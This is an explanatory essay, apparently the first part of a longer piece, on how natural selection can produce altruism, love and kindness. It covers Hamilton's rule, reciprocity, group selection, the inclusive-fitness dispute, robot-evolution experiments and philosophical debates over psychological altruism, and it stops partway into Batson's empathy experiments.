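# Whether evolution can produce wisdom, love and kindness, and whether evolved values can ground good futures

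## Natural selection, altruism and the question

Researchers who study the evolution of altruism ask how natural selection, which favours whatever reproduces best, could produce animals that help others to their own detriment. The subject is broader in humans. People form lasting attachments to particular individuals (love), many are ready to help others who are not their kin (kindness), and some judge well what matters and act on that judgement (wisdom). Biologists and psychologists try to explain where these capacities came from, and philosophers ask what the explanation means for ethics.

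Natural selection has no foresight and no concern for anyone, yet it produced creatures that plan for decades and worry about strangers. Charles Darwin saw part of this puzzle in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he remarked that a man who would die rather than betray his comrades would often leave no children to inherit his character. Samir Okasha quotes the passage in *Biological Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

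### How selection works

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when organisms differ in ways that affect how much they reproduce and that their offspring inherit. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, an early statement of evolutionary psychology, describe this as feedback, in which a design's effects on reproduction change how common that design is later.

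Natural selection requires that differences in design cause the differences in reproduction. If lightning kills the brown sheep in a flock, white sheep become more common, but no selection has taken place because colour did not affect which sheep died. For this reason, the anthropologist Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, called it seriously misleading to equate natural selection with "mere differential reproduction". Fitness likewise means a variant's expected reproductive success, not the number of offspring that one bearer happens to leave.

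Natural selection favors types that leave more surviving offspring than their rivals. Suppose that an asexual organism, type A, leaves 11 surviving offspring for every 10 that type B leaves, and that A starts as 1% of the population. The ratio of A to B grows by 10% each generation, so A makes up half the population after about 48 generations and 99% after about 96, whether the population as a whole is growing or dying out.

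Future benefits don't affect this arithmetic. A variant that would save the species in a drought a thousand years from now does not spread any faster today because of it. In 1966 the biologist George Williams criticised colleagues for claiming that evolution prepares for later events, and Tooby and Cosmides extend his criticism to the present. Selection in past generations shaped the organisms now alive, and today's conditions could not have influenced it.

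Natural selection also does not favor traits because they are good for the population. Okasha imagines a group of vervet monkeys in which some give an alarm call when they see a predator and others keep quiet. The call warns the group but draws attention to the caller. A silent monkey hears the others' warnings and runs less risk, so, other things being equal, silence spreads and the group loses its alarm callers.

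Okasha also gives payoffs for a case with the same structure, which game theorists call a Prisoner's Dilemma. When two altruists meet, each receives 11 units of fitness. When two selfish organisms meet, each receives 5. In a mixed pair, the selfish organism receives 20 and the altruist receives nothing. If pairs form at random and a share *p* of the population is altruistic, an altruist can expect 11*p* and a selfish organism 5 + 15*p*. The selfish organism therefore always expects 5 + 4*p* more than the altruist. Average fitness in the population is 5 + 10*p* − 4*p*², which falls as altruists become rarer.

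| Share of altruists | Expected fitness of an altruist | Expected fitness of a selfish organism | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.9 | 18.5 | 10.8 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 12.5 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

So selfishness spreads at every stage, and as it does, the average organism becomes worse off, falling from 11 units when all are altruists to 5 when none are. Many mid-twentieth-century ecologists and ethologists, including Konrad Lorenz, assumed that selection serves the group or the species. The model shows why that assumption isn't justified. Real vervets do give alarm calls, though, so the model must leave something out. The problem is probably its assumption that organisms pair at random. Hamilton's rule, explained in the next section, gives the condition under which helping relatives can spread.

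### Causes, motives and two senses of altruism

When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed sting stays in the victim and tears out of her body, and she dies. Biologists explain such behaviour at two levels. An ultimate explanation gives the reason selection favoured the trait. William FitzPatrick, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, points out that the colony is one large family, whose workers are typically sisters and daughters of the queen. A sterile worker has no offspring, but the relatives she defends are likely to carry copies of her genes, including those that make her sting. A proximate explanation describes how the trait works in the living animal, including which signals provoke the bee and which nerves and muscles drive the sting. Both explanations can be true at once, and neither requires the bee to want anything.

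The word "altruism" also has two senses, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's own reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the motive. The bee is an extreme example, and it presumably has no motives at all. Okasha recommends counting these effects over a whole lifetime, so that a favour that is later repaid with a larger one does not qualify. Psychological altruism is wanting another's good for its own sake, regardless of how this affects reproduction.

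A man who pays for a village well to win his neighbours' praise is not a psychological altruist, because their welfare is only his means to applause. Whether he is a biological altruist depends on how the gift affects reproduction, whatever his motive. If the money would have fed more children of his own and the praise brings him nothing, he is a biological altruist, but if his new reputation wins him a wife and useful allies and he ends up with more descendants, he is not. A retired nurse who sits with a dying stranger out of concern for him is a psychological altruist, but she may affect nobody's reproduction, in which case she is not a biological one. The philosopher Elliott Sober concluded that either kind of altruism can occur without the other, and Okasha follows him. Piccinini and Schulz, also philosophers, add that a disposition to psychological altruism may be biologically altruistic,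 mutually beneficial or biologically selfish, depending on how it affects the helper's fitness.

Biologists disagree about one borderline case. Suppose an action gives the actor 10 extra offspring and its partner 20. The actor gains in absolute terms but falls behind its partner. The biologist D. S. Wilson calls this weak altruism and argues that it spreads only because pairs or groups containing such actors do better than other groups. His critics reply that the actor has 10 more offspring than a non-actor with the same partner would, so the behaviour benefits the individual and can spread even when pairs form at random. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about which comparison should count as selection between individuals. The standard definition of biological altruism excludes this case because it requires an absolute loss to the actor.

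Okasha rejects the more popular worry that all altruism is fake because "selfish" genes lie behind it. He answers that genes do not literally try to do anything. Any trait that evolves by natural selection must, on the whole, have increased the frequency of the genes behind it. If that made the trait selfish, only behaviour that cannot evolve would count as altruistic. He also cites Sober's argument that, if good care of children raises fitness, parents who really care may leave more descendants than parents who only pretend to. This argument seems right, but it shows only that selection can produce sincere concern, not how often it did or for whom.

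### Why organisms do not pursue fitness

A woman who adopts an unrelated baby instead of having one of her own may come to love the child as much as any mother could, but her choice lowers her fitness. Okasha notes that adoption does not help the adopter's kin and that she stands to gain little in return. Her choice would be a gross mistake if human beings calculated fitness, but she was never trying to maximise it, and she is not mistaken about what she wants.

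A likely explanation for adoption is that parental attachment responds to cues, such as a small dependent child in one's daily care, and that among human ancestors those cues usually went together with kinship. Birds similarly tend to care for whatever young they find in their nests, a tendency that cuckoos exploit. For human adoption, this explanation remains a hypothesis. People also adopt for reasons they have thought about, and Okasha uses the case to warn that evolutionary ideas should be applied to human behaviour with care.

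Tooby and Cosmides discuss a case with a more definite mechanism. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children who grew up together in small groups from their earliest years later showed little sexual interest in one another. Inbreeding is dangerous because it brings harmful recessive genes together. In ancestral conditions, children who grew up together were often siblings, so a mechanism that turned early closeness into sexual indifference reduced the danger. In the kibbutzim, the mechanism produced the same indifference between children who weren't related. A researcher who expected people to maximise fitness would have to look for a hidden advantage in avoiding suitable, available partners, and Tooby and Cosmides remark that a determined researcher can always construct one.

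Elsewhere, the same two researchers put the point more briefly, writing that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers" (quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*). The wiki gives the example of human taste, which fits an environment where calories were scarce and still works the same way where they are plentiful. A person who eats too many calories and too few micronutrients therefore does not start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

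In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests why natural selection did not produce creatures that want to maximise their fitness. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness (reproductive success that also counts effects on relatives) before the twentieth century. Long before that, animals had brains that could learn but could not foresee that sugar in autumn would mean fat in winter and offspring the next summer. Selection could still favour brains that found sugar rewarding, because the taste was immediate and reliably went with later reproduction. When human ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences, they used the new ability to get what they already found rewarding. This small change was far easier to evolve than a complete redesign of motivation. Yudkowsky's history is informal, and nobody has tested it as a sequence of events, but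 it accounts for why the species that discovered evolution also invented contraception.

Austin Hughes argued in 1987 that a biological explanation of widespread current behaviour should appeal to its contribution to fitness now. Tooby and Cosmides reply that present consequences come too late to have caused present designs. They accept that it can help to think of animals as maximising fitness, and this assumption will often predict behaviour well where present conditions resemble past ones. Saying that the adoptive mother maximises fitness "as far as her evolved psychology can tell" saves the claim only by making it compatible with almost anything an evolved creature might do.

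### By-products and optimisation

Tooby and Cosmides sort the outcomes of evolution into adaptations, by-products and random effects. A by-product is a trait that selection did not itself favour but that comes with one it did. For example, the whiteness of bone is a by-product of the minerals that make it strong. The adoptive mother's love, by contrast, is probably an adaptation at work outside the conditions in which selection favoured it.

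Showing that a trait is an adaptation rather than a by-product requires evidence that it solves an ancestral problem too efficiently, precisely and reliably for the fit to be due to chance. By-products are easy to propose, since anyone can describe an organism in endless ways that have nothing to do with function. The same uncertainty applies to morality. FitzPatrick describes the common view that the capacity for moral judgement is an adaptation, and the alternative that it is a by-product of general intelligence. He adds that, on either view, the origin of the capacity does not settle where particular moral judgements come from.

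Natural selection is an optimisation process, meaning one that repeatedly favours some variants over others by a criterion, whether or not a mind directs it. A breeder who lets only her calmest dogs have puppies is running another, as is an engineer who tests fifty propellers and bases the next fifty on the best. Unlike natural selection, the breeder and the engineer know what they want and can give up a small gain now for a larger one later. In all three cases, the product need not have the criterion as its own goal, just as a dog bred for calmness does not aim to be calm. Yudkowsky writes that evolution's single criterion "splintered into a thousand shards of desire", including the love of children, sweet food and music. We therefore cannot infer what a creature cares about from the criterion that shaped it. A process whose criterion is not kindness may still produce kind creatures, but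 it is not guaranteed to.

### Three questions

FitzPatrick warns that we cannot simply infer what is right, or whether moral truths exist, from a scientific explanation of moral capacities. The example of the adoptive mother helps to keep these issues separate.

Yudkowsky later devoted a dialogue to what caused her to be capable of such love. Biologists and psychologists study this question with models, experiments and comparisons between species, and the same methods apply to compassion, kindness and moral reasoning. A related question is whether the outcome was likely or due to luck.

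Suppose a mother reads a complete evolutionary account of why she loves her child. Does it give her a reason to doubt that her child matters, to trust her love more, or neither? This is a question about justification, and the account does not answer it by itself, because hostility to outsiders might have an equally good evolutionary explanation.

A further question is whether capacities like hers can shape a good future and survive into it. Her love may be an entirely trustworthy guide to how she should treat this child but a poor guide to what a whole civilisation should aim at. And if less kind people or institutions outcompete kinder ones, kindness could disappear without anyone having shown anything wrong with it.

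## How selection can favour costly help

In Okasha's model, selfish organisms outcompete altruists because they meet altruists just as often as altruists do and never give up fitness to help. Nowak (2006) generalises the problem in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*. An altruist gives up an amount of fitness *c* so that its partner gains a larger amount *b*, while a selfish organism accepts help and gives none. Two altruists each gain *b* − *c*, and two selfish organisms gain nothing. In a mixed pair, the selfish organism gains *b* and the altruist loses *c*.

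Suppose a population of *N* contains *i* altruists and is well mixed, so that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. An altruist can meet *i* − 1 other altruists among *N* − 1 possible partners, so it expects *b*(*i* − 1)/(*N* − 1) − *c*. A selfish organism can meet all *i* of them and expects *bi*/(*N* − 1). The selfish organism does better by *c* + *b*/(*N* − 1), however many altruists there are, and in a large population this gap is close to *c*. Making the help more valuable does not close the gap, because altruists and selfish organisms receive it about equally. Costly help can spread only if its benefits go to helpers more often than to others.

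### Relatives

When an animal inherits a copy of a gene from a parent, a full sibling has an even chance of inheriting the same copy. If it doesn't, its copy is no more likely than a random animal's to be the same variant. So if a variant makes its carriers helpful, a helper's sibling is more likely to carry it than a non-helper's sibling, and the difference in probability is 1/2. This difference is the relatedness, *r*, which is 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 0 for unrelated animals.

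The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 how large *r* must be for help to spread. To derive his rule, let *x* be 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish organism, and let *y* be the share of altruists among those whose behaviour affects it. If *a* is the fitness that it would have when nobody helped anybody, its actual fitness is

*W* = *a* − *cx* + *by*.

George Price later found an equation that links fitness to evolutionary change. If offspring inherit the variant unchanged, the altruists' share of the population, *p*, changes in one generation by

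Δ*p* = Cov(*W*, *x*) / (average fitness).

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive here when altruists have more offspring than selfish organisms do. Putting the expression for *W* into Price's equation gives

Δ*p* = Var(*x*) × (*rb* − *c*) / (average fitness).

Var(*x*) is the variance of *x*, equal to *p*(1 − *p*), and *r* is Cov(*x*, *y*)/Var(*x*), which is the share of altruists around an average altruist minus the share around an average selfish organism. The variance and the average fitness are both positive, so altruists become more common exactly when *rb* > *c*. This is Hamilton's rule, and *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule* (2016) derives it in the same way. In a large, well-mixed population, *r* is 0 and the bracket equals −*c*, so altruists become less common, as before.

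Suppose that an animal has one fewer offspring because it helps a relative, and the relative has three more. For a full sibling, *rb* is 1.5, more than the one offspring lost, so the helpful variant spreads. For a first cousin, *rb* is only 0.375, so it does not spread. Help for a single cousin would have to give it more than eight extra offspring. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly said that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which his genes would break even. But a single act can help many relatives at once. If a monkey's alarm call loses it one offspring and gives three cousins three more each, the call satisfies the rule, since 1/8 × 9 = 1.125. If vervets live among relatives, this may be part of why they call.

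Kinship matters here only because it makes *r* positive. Hamilton noted in 1975 that the result is the same if altruists recognise one another or settle in the same places for some other reason.

### Repeated encounters and reputation

Unrelated animals can also keep up costly help if they meet often enough. The biologist Robert Trivers called this reciprocal altruism, and game theorists study it with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One simple strategy in that game, tit for tat, is to help at the first meeting and then do whatever the partner did last time. If the probability that the same two individuals will meet again after any encounter is *w*, they can expect 1/(1 − *w*) encounters in all.

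Two tit-for-tat players help each other every time, so each earns (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A player who never helps gets *b* from a tit-for-tat partner at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. In a population of tit-for-tat players, the strategy therefore beats constant refusal when

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives *b* − *c* > *b* − *bw*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*, one of Nowak's five rules. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the chance of another meeting must exceed one in three.

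Reciprocity can last under this condition, but the condition doesn't explain how it starts. A lone tit-for-tat player among players who never help loses *c* once to each new partner and gets nothing back. But tit for tat may not need many players to spread. If *w* is 0.9 and pairs form at random, it does better than never helping once it makes up more than one-eighteenth of the population, and a few families whose members already help one another might supply that many. By Okasha's lifetime standard, a successful reciprocator is not a biological altruist, so Trivers's theory explains how organisms evolve to accept a short-term loss but not a net loss.

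Two people who will never meet again can still gain from helping if others hear about it. In indirect reciprocity, helpers help everyone except people they know to be defectors, who do not help. Let *b* be the benefit of being helped, *c* the loss to the helper, and *q* the probability that a helper knows the reputation of the person he meets. When two helpers meet, each gets *b* − *c*. A defector who meets a helper is helped only if the helper has not heard about him, so he expects *b*(1 − *q*). When most people are helpers, helpers do better than defectors if *b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

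The two conditions have the same form because direct and indirect reciprocity have the same payoff matrix, as Ito and Tanimoto (2020) found when they recalculated their earlier results in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*. In both cases, players who know that someone defected earlier stop helping him, whether they learned it from experience or from gossip.

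This simple model leaves out how people should judge a refusal. If every refusal damages the refuser's reputation, helpers have a reason to stop turning away known defectors. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) modelled how selection and mutation would shape a population's norms for judging such cases. The norm that emerged gives a good reputation to anyone who helps a good person or refuses a bad one, and a bad reputation to anyone who does the opposite. Under this norm, an unconditionally kind person earns a bad reputation when she helps someone who already has one.

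Among humans, reciprocity and reputation matter alongside kinship. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024) describes kinship as an important predictor of who helps whom in most network studies, but people also help well beyond their circle of relatives. They can also leave partners who disappoint them, and the section on kindness to non-relatives considers whether this partner choice favours sincere commitment.

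### Groups

Altruists can also gain from the way a population divides up. If individuals deal only with fixed neighbours on a network, for example, altruists can survive in clusters. Nowak's condition for this is that *b*/*c* exceeds the average number of neighbours.

Suppose a population splits into two groups of 100, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20. Each individual has 10 offspring, plus 5 times the share of altruists in its group, but helping others leaves each altruist with one fewer.

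| | Group with 80 altruists | Group with 20 altruists | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 13 | 10 | 12.4 |
| Offspring per selfish individual | 14 | 11 | 11.6 |
| Total offspring | 1,320 | 1,080 | 2,400 |
| Altruists' share before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Altruists' share after | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

The altruists' share falls within each group but rises in the whole population, because most altruists live in the group that grows faster.

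Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. On average, an altruist's group is 68% altruists (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%), and a selfish individual's group is 32% altruists. The difference, 0.36, is *r*, which can be positive even if group members aren't related in the ordinary sense. Each altruist adds 5 offspring to its group in total, so *b* is 5 and *rb* is 1.8, which exceeds the cost of 1 by 0.8. With a variance of 0.25 and an average fitness of 12, the formula for Δ*p* also gives the correct rise in the altruists' share, 0.25 × 0.8/12, or 1.7 percentage points.

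The result depends on how unevenly the altruists are divided between the groups. If the groups held about 72 and 28 altruists, the altruists' share of the total population would stay the same, and with 60 and 40 it would fall. If groups of 100 formed at random from a large population, *r* would average about 0.01, which is too low for altruism to spread with these fitness effects. The groups must also break up and re-form from time to time. If they stayed apart permanently, selfish individuals would eventually take over both.

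Price's equation can separate changes between groups from changes within them. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) gives the full equation, which has a second term for changes between parents and offspring. If we treat each group as a parent, the covariance term measures how much the more altruistic group outgrows the other, which adds 3.0 percentage points to the altruists' share. The second term measures the altruists' losses within groups, which subtracts 1.3 points. Biologists call this combination of selection between and within groups multilevel selection.

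Elliott Sober and D. S. Wilson used a nearly identical example in *Unto Others* (1998) to argue that group selection is a real force that favours altruism, while individual selection favours selfishness. In their version, altruists get nothing from their own acts and rise to 51.6%. Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, accepts the numbers but rejects the interpretation. He points out that Sober and Wilson calculate the outcome from the fitness of altruists and selfish individuals in each group, without needing a value for the fitness of a group. Nor does a successful group produce more groups, since its members' offspring all return to a common pool. In his view, altruists simply do well among other altruists and too poorly among the selfish.

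The members' average fitness is 13.2 in one group and 10.8 in the other. Gildenhuys seems right that these averages cannot show that the group itself is a cause. But his account and Sober and Wilson's predict the same change, and both require altruists to be clustered.

### The dispute over inclusive fitness

Hamilton also proposed a measure of an organism's success, called inclusive fitness. It counts the organism's own offspring, leaving out the effects of its neighbours' behaviour, then adds the effect of its own behaviour on each neighbour's offspring, multiplied by *r*. For decades biologists used it to explain eusociality, in which some members of a colony give up reproduction to raise the young of others, as worker ants do.

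Nowak, Tarnita and the entomologist Edward O. Wilson argued in *The evolution of eusociality* (2010) that biologists should stop relying on inclusive fitness theory. Wilson had once been one of the theory's main supporters, as Woodford recalls in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (2019).

Part of their case concerned ants, bees and wasps, in which fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males. Full sisters therefore have a relatedness of 3/4, which makes them more closely related to each other than a mother is to her daughters. For this reason, many biologists expected eusociality mainly in species with this system, and early evidence supported this. But termites were always an exception, and researchers later found eusocial beetles, shrimp and mole rats with ordinary sex determination, until the statistical association disappeared. About 70,000 known species of parasitoid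 wasps and their relatives have the system but are not eusocial. Nowak and colleagues thought the most important factor was a defensible nest within reach of food. They regarded close relatedness in colonies as a consequence of eusociality rather than its cause.

They also objected more broadly, on mathematical grounds, that inclusive fitness gives exact answers only when selection is weak, individuals interact in pairs, the effects of their actions simply add up and the population has one of a few special structures. Many models yield a condition of the form "something" > *c*/*b*, but the "something" is usually not relatedness. Where inclusive fitness works, it gives the same answer as an ordinary calculation of which type reproduces more, so Nowak and colleagues saw no need for it.

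Okasha's payoffs show why additivity matters. An altruist's help is worth 15 units to a selfish partner but only 11 to another altruist. Suppose half the time an organism meets a copy of its own type and otherwise meets a random member of the population, so that *r* is 0.5. Altruists then spread when rare but stop at 25% of the population. Hamilton's rule with fixed values of *b* and *c* cannot predict this, because it implies that altruists either keep spreading or disappear.

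The 2010 article drew several hostile responses, one with 137 signatories. In *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (2015), Liao, Rong and Queller examined the critics' own model of eusociality and found nothing in it that refuted kin selection. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution*, accused Liao and colleagues of distorting the original argument. On the insects, at least, the two sides were closer than their language suggested. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, took the critics to mean that relatedness does matter, but that other factors decide which species become eusocial when relatedness is high and constant. They answered that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule. If *r* is the same everywhere, differences in *b* and *c* must decide which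 species become eusocial, and a well-stocked nest worth defending could easily raise *b*.

Van Veelen explains how some theorists could claim that Hamilton's rule always holds while others claimed that it almost never does. Price's equation is an identity, so it balances for any set of parents and offspring. Anyone can fit a straight line to the data, read off values for benefit and cost, and get a correct equation, but those values may be meaningless. In one of his simulations of a non-social trait, fitness depended on the square of a genetic score and had no linear component, yet a straight-line fit gave a linear effect of 0.984 and the equation still balanced.

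He instead proposes a family of rules, from simple ones to ones that allow for interacting effects, with ordinary statistics used to choose the one that suits a given population. One sign that a rule suits the population is that its constants do not change when the mix of types changes. The classical rule fails this test for Okasha's payoffs, so they need a rule with an extra term. This seems a sensible way to settle the argument, although field biologists will still need a way to measure the effects.

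Biologists still argue about how to define inclusive fitness. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) defend Hamilton's definition against Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions, who imagine a species in which one member of a pair can raise two offspring only if the other helps. If we leave out every offspring that depends on help, breeding scores 0 and helping scores 2*r*, so an animal should give up breeding to help even its most distant relative. Wild and West agree that this would be absurd but say that Hamilton's definition does not imply it. To avoid counting an offspring twice, Hamilton removed only the effects of neighbours who differ from the population average, and he kept the help that everyone normally receives.

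### Robots that evolved to share

Nowak and colleagues also complained that nobody had tested inclusive fitness by measuring every quantity in the formula, which is very hard to do with wild animals. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, used a long-term study to show that caring for others' young lowers a bird's survival, but they too noted that few tests of Hamilton's rule existed.

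Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided the problem by setting the costs and benefits themselves. They simulated arenas that each held eight small wheeled robots, which searched for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. Each robot's 33 genes set the connection strengths in a small neural network that controlled its wheels and determined whether it shared the items it delivered. A robot that kept an item received *c* units of fitness. If it shared the item, it received nothing and the other seven robots divided *b* units equally.

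Each population had 200 groups of eight robots and evolved for 500 generations from random genes. Fitter robots were more likely to pass on their genes, with occasional mutation and recombination. The researchers controlled relatedness by varying the number of clones in each group. Eight copies of one robot gave an *r* of 1, seven copies and one unrelated robot gave about 0.75, and eight unrelated robots gave 0. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times.

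Sharing rose to a high level whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and fell close to zero whenever *r* was smaller. When the two were equal, the average level of sharing stayed near its starting value of 50%, but separate populations diverged widely, as we would expect if selection favoured neither more sharing nor less. The standardised variance between populations was 0.204 at the threshold, compared with 0.018 above it and 0.015 below it.

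The agreement is impressive because the robots' genetics violated several of the usual assumptions. In two combinations that the researchers examined closely, more than 40% of medium-sized mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter, so effects were often strong. The effect of a mutation also depended on other genes in nearly 60% of cases. But the researchers built in additive costs and benefits, since a shared item was worth the same however many other robots shared. The experiment therefore shows that Hamilton's rule can hold under strong selection and complicated genetics, but it does not address the objection about synergy between helpers.

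*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) reports a simpler comparison, using populations of 100 robots that had no memory of past encounters. Over 500 generations, robots that always worked with their own clones evolved to help often. Those with unrelated partners became efficient foragers but helped less often than they would have by accident, so they were avoiding it. Without memory, the robots could not reciprocate, so only relatedness could give helping an evolutionary advantage.

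### Helpful behaviour without motives

Nobody would say that these robots cared about each other. Waibel and colleagues note that kin selection doesn't require sophisticated mental abilities, nor does the rest of the theory. In Hamilton's rule, *b* and *c* stand for effects on reproduction, and *r* reflects who carries which variant. Either a reflex or a parent's devotion could therefore satisfy the rule.

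The same is true of *w* and *q*. A man who keeps careful accounts and a man who is simply fond of his friend may return favours in the same way. The models explain why either man might have evolved to help, but they do not show which of them selection was more likely to produce.

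## Love and compassion as concern for another's own sake

A father hears his baby crying at three in the morning and gets up. He may want the baby to be comfortable, or he may only want the noise to stop. He would pick up the baby either way, so theories of kinship and reciprocity do not distinguish between the two motives. But suppose he has good earplugs by the bed. If he only wants to end his own distress, he can put them in and go back to sleep, but if he is concerned for the baby, they won't help, because the baby would still be miserable. Psychologists who study motives often give people a similar way to relieve their own distress without helping, and see whether they still help.

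### What counts as concern

A man wants to go to the pharmacy to get medicine, and he wants the medicine to stop his headache. His desire to go to the pharmacy is instrumental, since he has it only because he thinks going will get him something else he wants. The chain has to end somewhere, and philosophers call the desire at the end an ultimate desire. Ultimate desires are unrelated to ultimate explanations in biology, since both instrumental and ultimate desires belong to the proximate explanation of what someone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* uses the distinction to define the two sides of an old debate. Psychological egoists hold that all ultimate desires are self-interested, while their opponents hold that people sometimes have an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being.

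Love involves concern for the other's good as well as lasting attachment. Compassion is concern at another's suffering, with a wish to relieve it, and it can be brief and felt for a stranger. People use "empathy" more loosely, but here it means feeling what another person feels, or something close to it. The social psychologist Daniel Batson uses it for what he also calls empathic concern. In-Mind's *Altruism*, which uses the word the same way, describes this as feeling for the other person rather than feeling as she does, which makes it close to compassion. Batson contrasts empathic concern with personal distress, which is one's own alarm or upset at seeing someone in trouble.

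Empathy, attachment and concern for another's own sake often occur separately. An airline passenger who catches his neighbour's panic has empathy in the ordinary sense, but he may only want to change seats. A surgeon can feel compassion for a patient without sharing her pain. A husband who would rather his wife were miserable with him than happy without him is attached to her but lacks the concern that love requires.

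A father who comforts his baby only to end his own distress is not a psychological altruist, even though the baby's suffering is what distresses him. But feeling relieved once the baby settles does not show that he is an egoist, because he may have wanted the baby to be comfortable and felt relieved as a result. Some motives are neither egoistic nor altruistic. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, pointed out that a vengeful person may want his enemy to suffer even when he gains nothing from it. Someone who helps purely out of duty is not self-interested either, but her ultimate desire is to do what is right, and she helps the other person only because duty requires it.

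### Whether selection favours parents who care

Elliott Sober and D. S. Wilson argued in *Unto Others* that natural selection probably led human parents to desire their children's welfare for its own sake. They chose parental care as their example because it normally raises the parent's own fitness, so their argument does not depend on how biological altruism evolves. Stich (2006) set out their reasoning in detail and rejected it in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*.

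Sober and Wilson compare three kinds of parent. An altruistic parent ultimately wants her child to do well. A hedonistic parent ultimately wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, but she feels good when her child does well and bad when it does not. A pluralist parent has both motives. Which kind evolved depends on which variants existed in ancestral populations, how much energy each psychology used and how reliably it led parents to look after their young. Sober and Wilson see no reason to think altruism was less available or used more energy, so they base their argument on reliability.

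Stich describes two ways a hedonistic parent might come to help her child. She might already feel bad because the child is in trouble and believe that helping will stop the feeling, or she might believe that she will feel bad later unless she helps. In both cases, her desire to help depends on a belief about her own feelings, whereas an altruistic parent needs no such belief.

Sober and Wilson point out that a hedonistic parent may sometimes learn that her child is in trouble without feeling pain. They add that a thriving child has to please her more than chocolate ice cream or a massage does, which would take "tricky engineering". Stich replies that fear has the same two weaknesses. The sight of a tiger has to frighten someone far more than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away, and the link between danger and fear will sometimes fail. Evolution could have produced a direct desire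 to avoid danger, but it produced fear. This seems a good reply. The philosopher Edouard Machery adds that altruistic parents have other ultimate desires, so their concern for their children also has to be the right strength.

Sober and Wilson also argue that two motives for helping a child are more reliable than one. If each failed independently in 10% of emergencies, a parent with both would fail to help in only 1%. Stich answers that backup systems have disadvantages and that evolution often hasn't produced them. Humans have only one heart and one liver, for example. The two motives would also not be fully independent, because both depend on the belief that the child needs help. A parent who doesn't notice that her child is ill won't act on either motive.

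Their remaining argument is that a hedonist can learn from experience to stop helping. Suppose a hedonistic father spends a month of nights walking a colicky baby and feels worse every time. If he helps only because he believes it will make him feel better, he now has good evidence that he was wrong, and he should lose interest in helping. An altruistic father would be just as tired, but he would have no reason to stop wanting the baby to be well.

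Stich finds this argument powerful but thinks a hedonist can answer it, because some of what the mind treats as information is not open to revision. On Noam Chomsky's theory, speakers follow grammatical rules that they cannot state, and holding a mistaken theory of grammar does not change how they talk. Stich calls such belief-like states sub-doxastic. If the representation "I will feel bad unless I help my child" were a state of this kind, a month of bad nights would not remove it. The father would help as reliably as an altruist, but still for the sake of his own feelings.

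This works better for one kind of hedonist than for the other. A mother who wants to end the pain she feels now might be unshakeably convinced that helping would end it, yet also notice that a drink would end it sooner. She would need a further fixed conviction that nothing else works. A mother who is convinced that she will feel bad unless she helps does not need a second conviction, because the first already rules out the drink. She would help in the same situations as an altruist, so natural selection could not favour the altruist for being more reliable. Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson have not excluded the possibility that parents are like this, and he seems to be right.

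Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson's conclusion in 2011, but later based the argument on effort instead of reliability. In *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither* (2016), he argued that an egoist has to work out how helping would serve her own interests, which takes time and attention that a direct desire to help would save. He accepted that selection for quicker decisions could also produce animals that help by habit, with no concern for anyone. The amount of effort saved is uncertain, because a fixed representation of the kind Stich describes might make the egoist's extra step almost instant.

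Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, argues that even if some or all human groups contain psychological altruists, evolution alone may not explain why. He points to the way people acquire social norms. His account is more plausible for concern about strangers than for parental love, since mammals cared for their young long before social norms existed.

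### Batson's experiments

Experiments might show whether people have an ultimate desire for others' welfare, even if evolutionary reasoning cannot. Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis proposes that empathic concern produces such a desire. He writes in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) that most Western thinkers have instead assumed that people who help others always want something for themselves.

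Showing that people who feel concern help more does not establish that they help for the other person's own sake. Egoists can explain the extra help as a way to relieve the helper's own distress, avoid blame or earn praise. Batson and his colleagues therefore varied whether helping was the best way to get one of these benefits. If people were after the benefit, they should help less when they could get it more easily without helping.

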